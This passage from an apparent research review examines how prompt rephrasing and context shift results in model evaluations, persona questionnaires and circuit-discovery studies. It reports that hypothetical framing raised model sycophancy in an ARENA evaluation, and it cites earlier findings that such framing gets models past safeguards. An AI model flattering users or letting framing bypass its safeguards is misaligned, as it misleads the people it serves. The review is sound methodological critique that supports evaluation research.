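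In 2026, a group at ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, spent five days testing whether rephrasing prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations. They used one test of honesty, one of willingness to persuade people of harmful claims, and one of sycophancy. A model rewrote the prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing, and 14 models answered them. The group did not find that more capable models were less affected or that deeper changes mattered more than superficial ones, though they had expected both. The same change often shifted the results of different models, or of the same model on different tests, in opposite directions.

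The small number of replies may explain some of this inconsistency. The group used two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and collected 20 replies to each original prompt but only four to each variation. The score for one model under one variation therefore rested on about eight yes-or-no judgments. If the true rate is 50%, eight judgments have a standard error of nearly 18 points, so a shift of less than about 40 points would usually go undetected. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room to move in one direction. The results are therefore weak evidence that models respond to rephrasing at random.

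The one consistent effect was that presenting the situation as hypothetical raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for most of that relationship. The effect appeared across models, so it is unlikely to be only sampling variation. But the group had three base prompts for sycophancy and did not see the same effect on the other two evaluations, so there is little evidence that it carries over to new items. They also acknowledge that they singled it out after seeing the results. The 14 models, 26 variations and three evaluations gave 1,092 combinations, and testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 55 false positives if nothing had an effect.

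Earlier research had reported that hypothetical framing can get models past their safeguards, so the group could have predicted the direction of the effect. A new study with that prediction made in advance and a few dozen base prompts would be a much better test. It would also need to check whether "hypothetically" makes agreement more reasonable, since agreeing with a user about an imaginary case may do no harm.

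The choice of contexts may matter as much as the number of replies. Before observing anyone, the camp researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers. The children and staff sorted situations by whether an encounter was friendly and whether it involved an adult or a peer. Mischel and Shoda warn that behavior will not vary meaningfully across situations that differ only in ways the researcher cares about. The ARENA group handpicked its 26 variations and later called the selection too arbitrary.

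### Unstable personality scores

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-source models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They asked the questions in 250 random orders and, separately, in 100 paraphrases. They set the temperature to zero in most experiments. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

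For scale, a model that answers 4 to a question in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. That is modest variation for a single answer, and larger models generally varied less than small ones. But among the four largest models in the paraphrase test, rewording the questions produced more variation than reordering them.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior, but the standard deviations do not settle this. Tokens were not chosen at random, so the differences between answers must come almost entirely from the order of the questions, and the effect easily exceeds sampling variation. But the team kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so changing the order also changed the history before each question. A model that consistently described itself as more anxious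 after a question about sadness could have the same standard deviation as one whose answers varied unpredictably.

The 250 orders could help distinguish these two models. A researcher could use half of them to estimate how each question affects the answer to the next, and then try to predict the answers in the other half. Good predictions would reveal a response to context. If the predictions failed, the answers might still follow a more complicated rule, but the claim of instability would be much stronger.

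Asking the models to reason first usually made their answers vary more from run to run. The team raised the temperature to 0.6 for these comparisons, so sampling could produce different reasoning in each run. Most of the reasoning models also assigned their final answer a higher probability, given the reasoning, than the versions without reasoning did. A model's apparent confidence in one reply is therefore poor evidence that it would give the same reply again.

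Context can change a model's questionnaire scores much more than repeating the questionnaire does. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found almost no variation when they repeated a personality questionnaire five times without added context. They then told four models and two agent systems that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points on scales with a maximum of 60. AutoGen, an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several places, whereas GPT-4o-mini alone typically lost about 2. The software around a model can therefore affect how its scores change with the situation.

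Yu and colleagues also compared the models with people, whose responses give a prediction from outside the experiment. For locations, that prediction was badly wrong about the order of the effects. A bar had the largest average effect on people and the smallest on all four models. The average may hide changes in particular traits, since Claude Sonnet 4 gained more than 7 points on at least one trait in a bar.

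### From questionnaires to behavior

A profile may carry over to new questionnaire items but not to what a model does in other tasks. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behavior in tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Post-training had reduced the variability of questionnaire answers on the five main personality traits by 40%. But only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance.

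They also told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy, which should rise with it if models resemble people, showed no detectable change. So a response that recurs reliably on a questionnaire may reveal little about how the model behaves outside questionnaires.

The problem is less severe when researchers observe the behavior itself. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave models the same personality instructions in four kinds of conversation, including a dispute over a refund and a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire. They favor interpreting the differences between settings as the kind of adaptation that people show, rather than as inconsistency.

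| Personality instruction | Agreement reached in refund dispute, high and low trait | Agreement reached in art rescue, high and low trait |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% and 0% | 90% and 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% and 20% | 80% and 40% |
| Neuroticism | 0% and 10% | 90% and 30% |

All models reached agreement more often over the art than in the refund dispute, a large and unsurprising effect of the situation. The more interesting claim is that a trait has different effects in different settings. Extraverted agents agreed more often than introverted ones over the art, but less often in the dispute. However, every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. If so, the reversal in the dispute is a difference of one conversation, and a gap as large as 80% against 40% would arise by chance about one time in six. The agents' concessions differed more clearly.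 In the dispute, agents told to be highly agreeable eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while those told to be disagreeable gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The instruction plausibly caused this difference, but the result doesn't show that the instruction's effect depends on the setting.

### Real people and simulated people

Several companies now sell simulated populations, in which a model plays thousands of people with fixed written profiles. Harry and Feng argue that these simulations go wrong because real people change so much with context. Part of their evidence comes from *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, in which Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three Reddit posts from different forums by each of 1,667 people and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. They report that 72–74% of the variance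 in the scores was within people and 26–28% was between them.

The second figure is probably much too high. If the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1, the three-post averages would still differ from person to person, with a variance of 1/3. Without a correction for this, the calculation would give (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25%, as the share of variance between people, even if people didn't really differ. When Harry and Feng made the correction, the share fell to about 1%.

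Almost all the variance is then within people, but it may not be a response to context, because the within-person share includes the noise. Harry, Ngong and colleagues prepared the posts for GPT-4o in two ways, and the two scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The overall profiles of a post agreed much better, at 0.71, but profiles will agree if some scales get higher scores than others in every post. Mischel and Shoda removed this kind of shared pattern from their data.

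Five predictions about specific forums are better evidence of a response to context. For example, the team expected posts in a forum for suicidal people to score higher on neuroticism and lower on feelings of competence. All five predictions held with both methods. So people do write differently in different forums, but the variance figures are weak evidence of how much of the variation comes from context.

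Harry and Feng also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the same users. With a fixed profile, 91% of the variance was between the simulated people. Adding a mention of the forum lowered this to 80%. Among the real users, it was 1%. This suggests that a model with a fixed profile changes too little from one context to another. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. The model rated its character directly, while the real users' scores came from a noisy reading of their posts, and that noise adds variance within each person, which lowers the share between people.

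They add a mathematical argument. The output of a simulation with a fixed profile depends only on the profile π, the situation X and random noise η. What is specific to a simulated person in a situation can therefore be written as

R = g(π, X) + η

If neither the profile nor the choice of situation carries any information about how a particular person differs from others of the same type, then R cannot correlate with those differences, however large the model is. This follows directly from the assumption, which a profile built from the person's behavior in many situations would violate. More importantly for language models, g can still be a rich and regular function of the situation even if the assumption holds, so a model can have a detailed situation profile of its own and still be unable to guess a particular stranger's.

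Harry and Feng also cite the Reddit study for the claim that models prompted with personas are "state-blind", meaning that they fail to track changes in context the way people do. Its experiment addressed the slightly different question of whether a model adapts to the state of the person it's talking to, not whether a character it plays changes across settings. Three models answered 127 questions from users whose prompts described them as, for instance, distressed or driven. The replies changed when a description was present, but differed little between descriptions.

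Even on that narrower question, the result is uncertain. The difference between descriptions just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The study measured the similarity of whole replies, so two replies to the same question will score as similar if they give the same advice, even if only one begins with reassurance. Interpreting the scores also requires knowing how similar two replies to an identical prompt are.

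A single sentence in the prompt can change what such a simulation appears to show. In another experiment, Harry and Feng simulated 6,632 people who rated advertisements for a clinical trial, and checked whether trust in the healthcare system changed the effect of one advertisement as it had in a published survey. With fixed profiles, five of six effects had the same direction as in the survey. After they added one sentence describing the advertisement's theme, none did. Guessing would get three right on average. If the team had tried only the first prompt, the five matches would have looked like a confirmed prediction.

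### Neurons and features for situations

If a model's behavior varies with the situation in a regular way, its activations should too. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. They told two 8-billion-parameter models to show either a high or a low level of a trait and asked them questions on 30 topics. They counted a neuron as a persona neuron for a given trait and topic if the share of output tokens on which it was active was at least 10 percentage points higher under one instruction than under the other.

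The sets of neurons depended on the topic. After the team reduced the activation patterns to a few main dimensions, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as different traits. Similar topics also lay close together, which random variation would not produce. But differences in subject matter could explain part of the pattern, because a model uses different words to write about cooking than about law, whatever its character. Although the team selected neurons by their response to personality instructions, it then compared how active those neurons were in each topic.

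Wei and colleagues also used the neurons to steer the models. For a new question, their method finds the most similar topics and strengthens the persona neurons for those topics. On a ten-point scale of how strongly Llama-3-8B expressed the intended trait, this method averaged 9.59, only slightly above the 9.43 for a neuron-based method that ignores topics.

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for what stays the same across situations. They wrote pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high in a trait and one low, and recorded an 8-billion-parameter model's activations as it processed them. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features with only a few active at once, to find those that respond more to one kind of reaction than the other.

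The chosen conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 reactions high in conscientiousness and 31 of 500 low in it. When the team rewrote the sentences with different words and grammar, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature was less robust, as the difference between its counts fell from 274 to 151. Strengthening or weakening the features also moved the model's advice in the expected direction in a separate set of situations. This is good evidence that a feature's effect carries over to new items, at least in one model.

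These results are compatible. Zhang, Wang and Su pooled many situations and kept the features that distinguished high from low reactions across them, so they were bound to find something like the stable level τ if it existed. Wei and colleagues analyzed each topic separately, which is better suited to finding the response s(X). A study that used both methods on the same model could estimate how much of the model's trait expression depends on τ and how much on s(X). The study would also have to vary the situation without telling the model which trait to show, because both teams started from material they had designed to express a trait.

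### Where the comparison with people fails

Mischel and Shoda trace a child's if–then signature to the child's experience and biology. A child who was teased yesterday may react differently today, so a pattern that persists for six weeks is a real finding. A language model usually starts each conversation with the same weights and no memory of earlier ones. Unless someone changes the weights, the prompt or the software, the probabilities of its replies will be practically the same next month. Stability over time is therefore weaker evidence of a coherent character in a model than in a child, and stability across new items matters more. The old profile may no longer apply to a new version of the model, because no life history connects the two versions.

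A researcher can send a model an identical prompt 100 times and measure the sampling variation directly. Researchers who study people can only estimate the noise, because the occasions they compare always differ in small ways. A child who is teased again, for example, remembers the earlier times. Repeating a prompt also takes much less effort than observing each child for 167 hours.

A prompt can also replace the character whose behavior the researcher wants to measure. A child who gets a warning is still the same child, but when Yu and colleagues tell a model that it has just lost its job, they may be putting the Assistant in a new situation or asking the model to play an unemployed person. Those are different experiments, and we can't tell from the questionnaire scores alone which one took place. Activations might help, since measures such as the Assistant Axis can show whether the model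 has moved away from its default character.

For the expense claim, the researcher could keep the system prompt fixed and vary only the style of the question, then repeat the comparison with a system prompt that makes the model a compliance officer. If the gap between formal and casual wordings disappeared, it would be a property of the default Assistant rather than of the network in general, and another developer's system prompt could remove it.

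## Whether differently worded prompts use different circuits

The 50-point gap in the expense example could come from a single circuit that handles both styles but receives different information about who is asking, or from different circuits engaged by the formal and casual wordings. Researchers can't determine which is true from the answers alone, so they look inside the model. They have mostly studied much simpler tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and they disagree about how much changing the prompt changes the circuit.

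### How researchers find a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, then writes several hundred prompts for one task. A common choice is indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Each prompt has a counterfactual partner that calls for a different answer. The researcher then

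1. scores every edge on every prompt, by how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when that edge carries its value from the counterfactual prompt (a form of activation patching)
2. averages each edge's scores over all the prompts
3. keeps the edges with the highest averages, using as few as will reach a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.

Patching every edge separately takes too many runs in a large model, so most studies estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. The most widely used method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual prompt and the original.

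Rai and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. G is the full model, and C is the circuit alone, with every other edge carrying counterfactual values. In the empty circuit, ∅, all edges carry counterfactual values. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 3, the circuit prefers it by 2, and the empty circuit prefers "John" by 1, the faithfulness is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75. A circuit that does worse than the empty one gets a negative score, and one that prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does gets a score above 1.

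Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, so the figure can look low even when half of each circuit's edges are shared.

### The assumption behind the average

Averaging the scores makes sense if the model handles every prompt the same way. One edge might score 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.5 on all of them. Both average 0.5, although the first belongs to a mechanism the model uses on only half the prompts. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the others averages zero and drops out of the circuit, even though it matters on every prompt. The 55% reporting rate in the expense example has the same problem.

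Rai and colleagues tested a case where the assumption is plainly false. They mixed addition problems with a task called entity binding, in which the prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each one, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found using addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found using entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found using the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

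Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit's faithfulness scores alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms. A circuit found on a dataset that mixes formal and casual wordings could also combine two mechanisms without the researcher noticing.

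### Circuits that change with the sample

Before attributing a difference between circuits to wording, we need to know how much circuits differ when the wording stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

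Some of the variation is in the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, where the team had enough compute for exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

The team then drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling prompts with replacement, and repeated circuit discovery on each. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, so if they are the same size, two of them share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the subject–verb sentences, but they are no evidence that rewording changes a circuit more than resampling does.

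Some of the largest differences are between circuits that match the full model poorly. Two versions of the procedure, applied to indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama, produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.07. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so the difference between them may not be evidence about how the model does the task. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove that a model has several equally good circuits, since some of it may come from small samples or rough estimates.

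At least some of the variation between circuits comes from the scoring. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the steps, while the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1 while the gradient is 0. The edge has changed the output by 2, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step, which gives the correct score of 2. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful.

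Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce instability by voting. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the dataset and keep only the components or edges that nearly all the runs select. With high confidence, these remain in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the share of votes required, p is the probability of leaving out each example, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers five changes. Putting the dataset into a new template changes every example, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A stable circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. In a large dataset that is half addition and half entity binding, nearly every subset would contain both, so the vote would probably keep edges for both.

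### Templates with different circuits

Circuits still depended on the template when scoring improved. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb sentences from many templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

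The templates in this experiment differ in grammar as well as wording. The verb has to agree with the first noun after "The book from the tables", but with the second after "The books that the author". Finding the right noun takes different steps in each case, even if a person applies one rule to both. So the result is good evidence that one grammatical task can involve several circuits, but weaker evidence that paraphrasing alone would change the circuit.

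Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can list all the templates that might express the task. This would matter to anyone who wants to control a model by editing its circuits. In one example, patching a circuit they had found on another sentence should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favored singular ones.

They also tested models trained to have very few nonzero weights, which might have forced the templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount. The models may have been reusing scarce components for separate purposes.

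Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) describe what differs in more detail in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method traces a circuit for a single prompt, without patching, by working backward from the answer. For each attention head that contributes, it identifies the earlier components that caused the head to attend where it did, and the direction in activation space that each used. They call what a component writes along such a direction a signal.

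They applied the method to indirect object identification, using prompts with 15 surface wordings and two name orders. The answer was the first name in half the prompts ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…") and the second in the other half ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…"). In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by surface wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters that followed the surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "Then" or "While". So which prompts are interchangeable may depend on the model.

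One attention head in GPT-2 small moves the chosen name to the output whichever order the names appear in, but the signals it receives depend on the order. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and the later head responds to that mark. This method would select the wrong person when the answer is the first name, and in that case the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. These details are tentative because another language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check. Still, a list of the components involved would include this head in both cases without showing that its inputs differ.

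The same pattern appeared across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Translating the sentence evidently changed the circuit less than swapping the order of the names did.

### Testing a circuit on other prompts

We can't tell from this whether a circuit from one cluster would fail on prompts from another. To find out, we can use a transfer test, which runs the circuit on a kind of prompt that wasn't used to discover it.

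Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some differed in complexity (two people in the sentence or three), some in syntax (active or passive), and some in content (names or single letters). For each pair of variants, they tested whether the first variant's circuit was as faithful on the second variant's prompts as the second variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling error in the test prompts. The table counts the pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

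| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of its variants differ only in the position of the item the model must retrieve. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that item and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

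The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is more ambiguous. A sentence with three people may require everything a sentence with two does and more, in which case the circuit for the harder variant would work on the easier one but not the reverse. The two variants could also use separate mechanisms that partly overlap.

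The allowance for error is also incomplete, because the team resampled the test prompts but did not repeat the circuit discovery. If a second circuit discovered from the same variant fell equally short, some of the narrow failures might no longer count as failures. A drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is probably too large to be explained by differences between discovery runs.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before discovery, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method records which edges matter for each example and clusters examples with similar patterns. It separated examples of different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants that failed both ways, 87–100% of examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping.

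The circuits from these clusters were less convincing. In four of the seven cases, different circuits clearly covered different variants, but circuits from random groups also did so in two. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The team also told the algorithm how many variants to expect, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know. Clustering may therefore be a good way to form hypotheses about a mixed dataset, but each hypothesis needs a transfer test.

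### Different edges with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found many circuits that differed in structure but did much the same thing. Each prompt contains a sequence of five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and the same sequence again, after which the model should repeat the target. The team varied only how common the words were in the training data.

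The study used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, and drew three datasets for each. It ran circuit discovery on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The discovery method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.

In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly but statistically detectably more than two from different bands. In the largest model, on average only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions. Someone who compared only the edges might have concluded that large models process rare and common words with different mechanisms.

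The team checked this in several ways:

- They took the edges common to all conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. Edges that served only one band should have helped the others much less.
- They kept only edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, these closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit.
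- They replaced a model's activations at the last position with those from a prompt in another band. In the same four models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Repeating the discovery within one band also produced different edges. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three runs, yet a circuit from one dataset worked about as well on another from the same band. Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant routes, and that small differences in the data determine which ones the algorithm keeps.

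To check that the test could detect a known functional difference, the team also trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue words. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling feed-forward layers did the reverse. The team then ran the full procedure on those six.

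The table compares this control with the largest Pythia model and includes a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement. Transfer efficiency is the accuracy gained in other conditions by adding the edges specific to one condition, divided by the accuracy gained in that condition.

| What varied | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, copying task | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
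| Word frequency, subject–verb agreement | 0.59 | 0.54 | 98% |
| Copying or memorized answer | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The control makes it hard to dismiss the frequency result as a failure of the procedure. But the control is an easy case, because its two rules depend on different types of component. The team acknowledges that passing it doesn't show the procedure would detect naturally competing mechanisms in a pretrained model.

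The circuits also didn't all transfer perfectly. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were correct on 92.1% of higher-frequency prompts, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands were correct on only 71.7% of lower-frequency prompts. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the low-frequency circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the higher-frequency ones. Some of the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues counted could also occur without two distinct mechanisms. Size can't be the reason there, though, because all their circuits kept the same share of edges.

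### Components, edges and neurons

Whether two prompts seem to use the same circuit also depends on what the circuit is made of. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) with circuits made of individual neurons. They used six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested whether a circuit was consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task.

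The component circuits were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half the examples, but disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific but much less consistent. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's, but only 4% of an example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples. In one model, circuits made of learned features instead of neurons were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

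Feed-forward blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. These blocks probably do work that almost any task requires.

Li and Subramani found that even addition and science questions largely use the same components, while two examples of a single task largely use different neurons. They did not study rewording, but their results suggest that a formal and a casual prompt would probably seem to use the same circuit when compared by component and different circuits when compared by neuron. Neither result would show much about the effect of wording without a comparison between prompts that share a wording.

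The way researchers run a circuit can also make it harder to tell whether prompts use different circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of an incomplete circuit's apparent success can therefore come from edges that the discovery method left out.

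### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the teams changed different parts of the prompt. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the target in the same place, so the same rule still works. Changing the template can move the relevant noun, add another person, or reverse the order of the names, so a step that worked before may select the wrong word.

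The two teams that ran transfer tests also got consistent results on similar tasks. All nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. Makou and colleagues used a similar copying task, and its circuits in Pythia-160M still transferred when the team removed the ten filler words. So a model doesn't always use a different mechanism for a new template. Copying may be unusually robust, since the model can match repeated words without using the rest of the sentence.

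The subject–verb results are harder to compare because Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between groups of templates, while Makou and colleagues found broad transfer within one template. The lack of overlap is much more extreme than anything in the frequency experiment, and sampling noise wouldn't sort templates into two groups. The two groups of circuits might still work on each other's sentences, which measuring overlap can't rule out.

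Overlap is a poor guide in other studies as well. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.23 between the component circuits that two discovery methods produced for the same task, while one of those methods, EAP-IG, produced circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. Overlap therefore carries some information, but not enough to classify a particular pair.

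Transfer tests directly measure whether the differing edges matter, but their results can be misleading. A circuit that combines two mechanisms will transfer to both, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did. Makou and colleagues' method also keeps or removes an edge at every position in the text at once, so two conditions could use the same edge at different positions and their circuits would still transfer. This is a minor concern when the template is fixed, but a larger one when word order varies between templates.

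A more decisive study of wording would apply Makou and colleagues' design to templates. Researchers would find several circuits for each template, test them in both directions between templates while keeping only the selected edges, and include a control with a known difference. If circuits failed to transfer between templates, the result would be convincing only if circuits from the same template did transfer to one another.

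### From names and verbs to advice

All these studies use simple tasks, mostly in small models. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. In nearly every task, the model only has to give one short answer that is clearly right or wrong. None of the tasks involves values, advice or a choice of persona, so the studies do not show whether formal and casual wordings of the expense question use different circuits. Méloux and colleagues note that instability may look different in open-ended text.

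When the names in a sentence change places, the right answer is still the person who receives the apple, and the question is whether the model finds that person in the same way. In the expense example, the answer itself changes with the style. A circuit found on formal prompts would pass a transfer test if, running alone on casual prompts, it reproduced the model's lower rate of recommending a report. That result would favor the explanation that a single circuit takes style as an input. If the circuit still recommended a report about 80% of the time, it would be missing whatever makes the model respond to slang.

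## Choosing which behavior a circuit analysis should explain

Before testing whether a single circuit handles both styles of the expense question, researchers have to decide what the circuit should reproduce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually do this. They pick a behavior, write prompts that produce it, and choose a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They then decide how finely to divide the network before they start patching.

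"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" includes the example prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with 18 or a higher number. The metric is the probability of the valid endings minus the probability of the invalid ones. The comparison prompts use a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no endings. With this setup, the automated method ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

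Conmy and colleagues explain that researchers choose clearly defined behaviors because the circuit will be easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vaguely defined behavior. This choice is sensible, but it favors behavior that hardly changes with context. Researchers who want a clean average will keep the prompts on which the model reliably succeeds. For instance, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), an early version of the study by Franco and colleagues, traces circuits only for prompts that the model answers correctly. If most studies select prompts this way, the published circuits will come mainly from tasks where context matters least, so we can't infer from them that context matters little in other tasks.

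The comparison prompts also affect which circuit a researcher finds, and Conmy and colleagues report that every method they tested was very sensitive to this choice. On two tiny networks built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from comparison prompts, but it recovered one of the circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. A circuit explains a difference between two conditions, so choosing the behavior to explain includes choosing the comparison condition.

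### Behavior before circuits

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should usually use experiments to break a behavior into its components before looking for its circuits. Different circuits can produce the same behavior, and one circuit can produce several behaviors. Disabling a circuit may show that a behavior depends on it without showing what the circuit computes. The paper also objects that researchers often use verbs such as "underlies" and "mediates" to restate the causal result as if it were an explanation.

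Krakauer and colleagues use the example of a study by Jonas and Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to a simulated video-game chip. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors and analyzed the chip's activity while it ran three games, but none of the methods came close to recovering the chip's known architecture. Krakauer and colleagues partly blame the choice of behavior, which was ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. They think an engineer copying the machine would start by working out what the chip has to do during play, such as updating the score and responding to the joystick.

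Their electric fish example is closer to the problem with prompts. These fish locate objects by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Researchers typically applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish interpret as communication from other fish, but prey distort only a small part of the field. When researchers switched to small distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed. A researcher who uses only formal prompts could similarly miss a mechanism in a language model.

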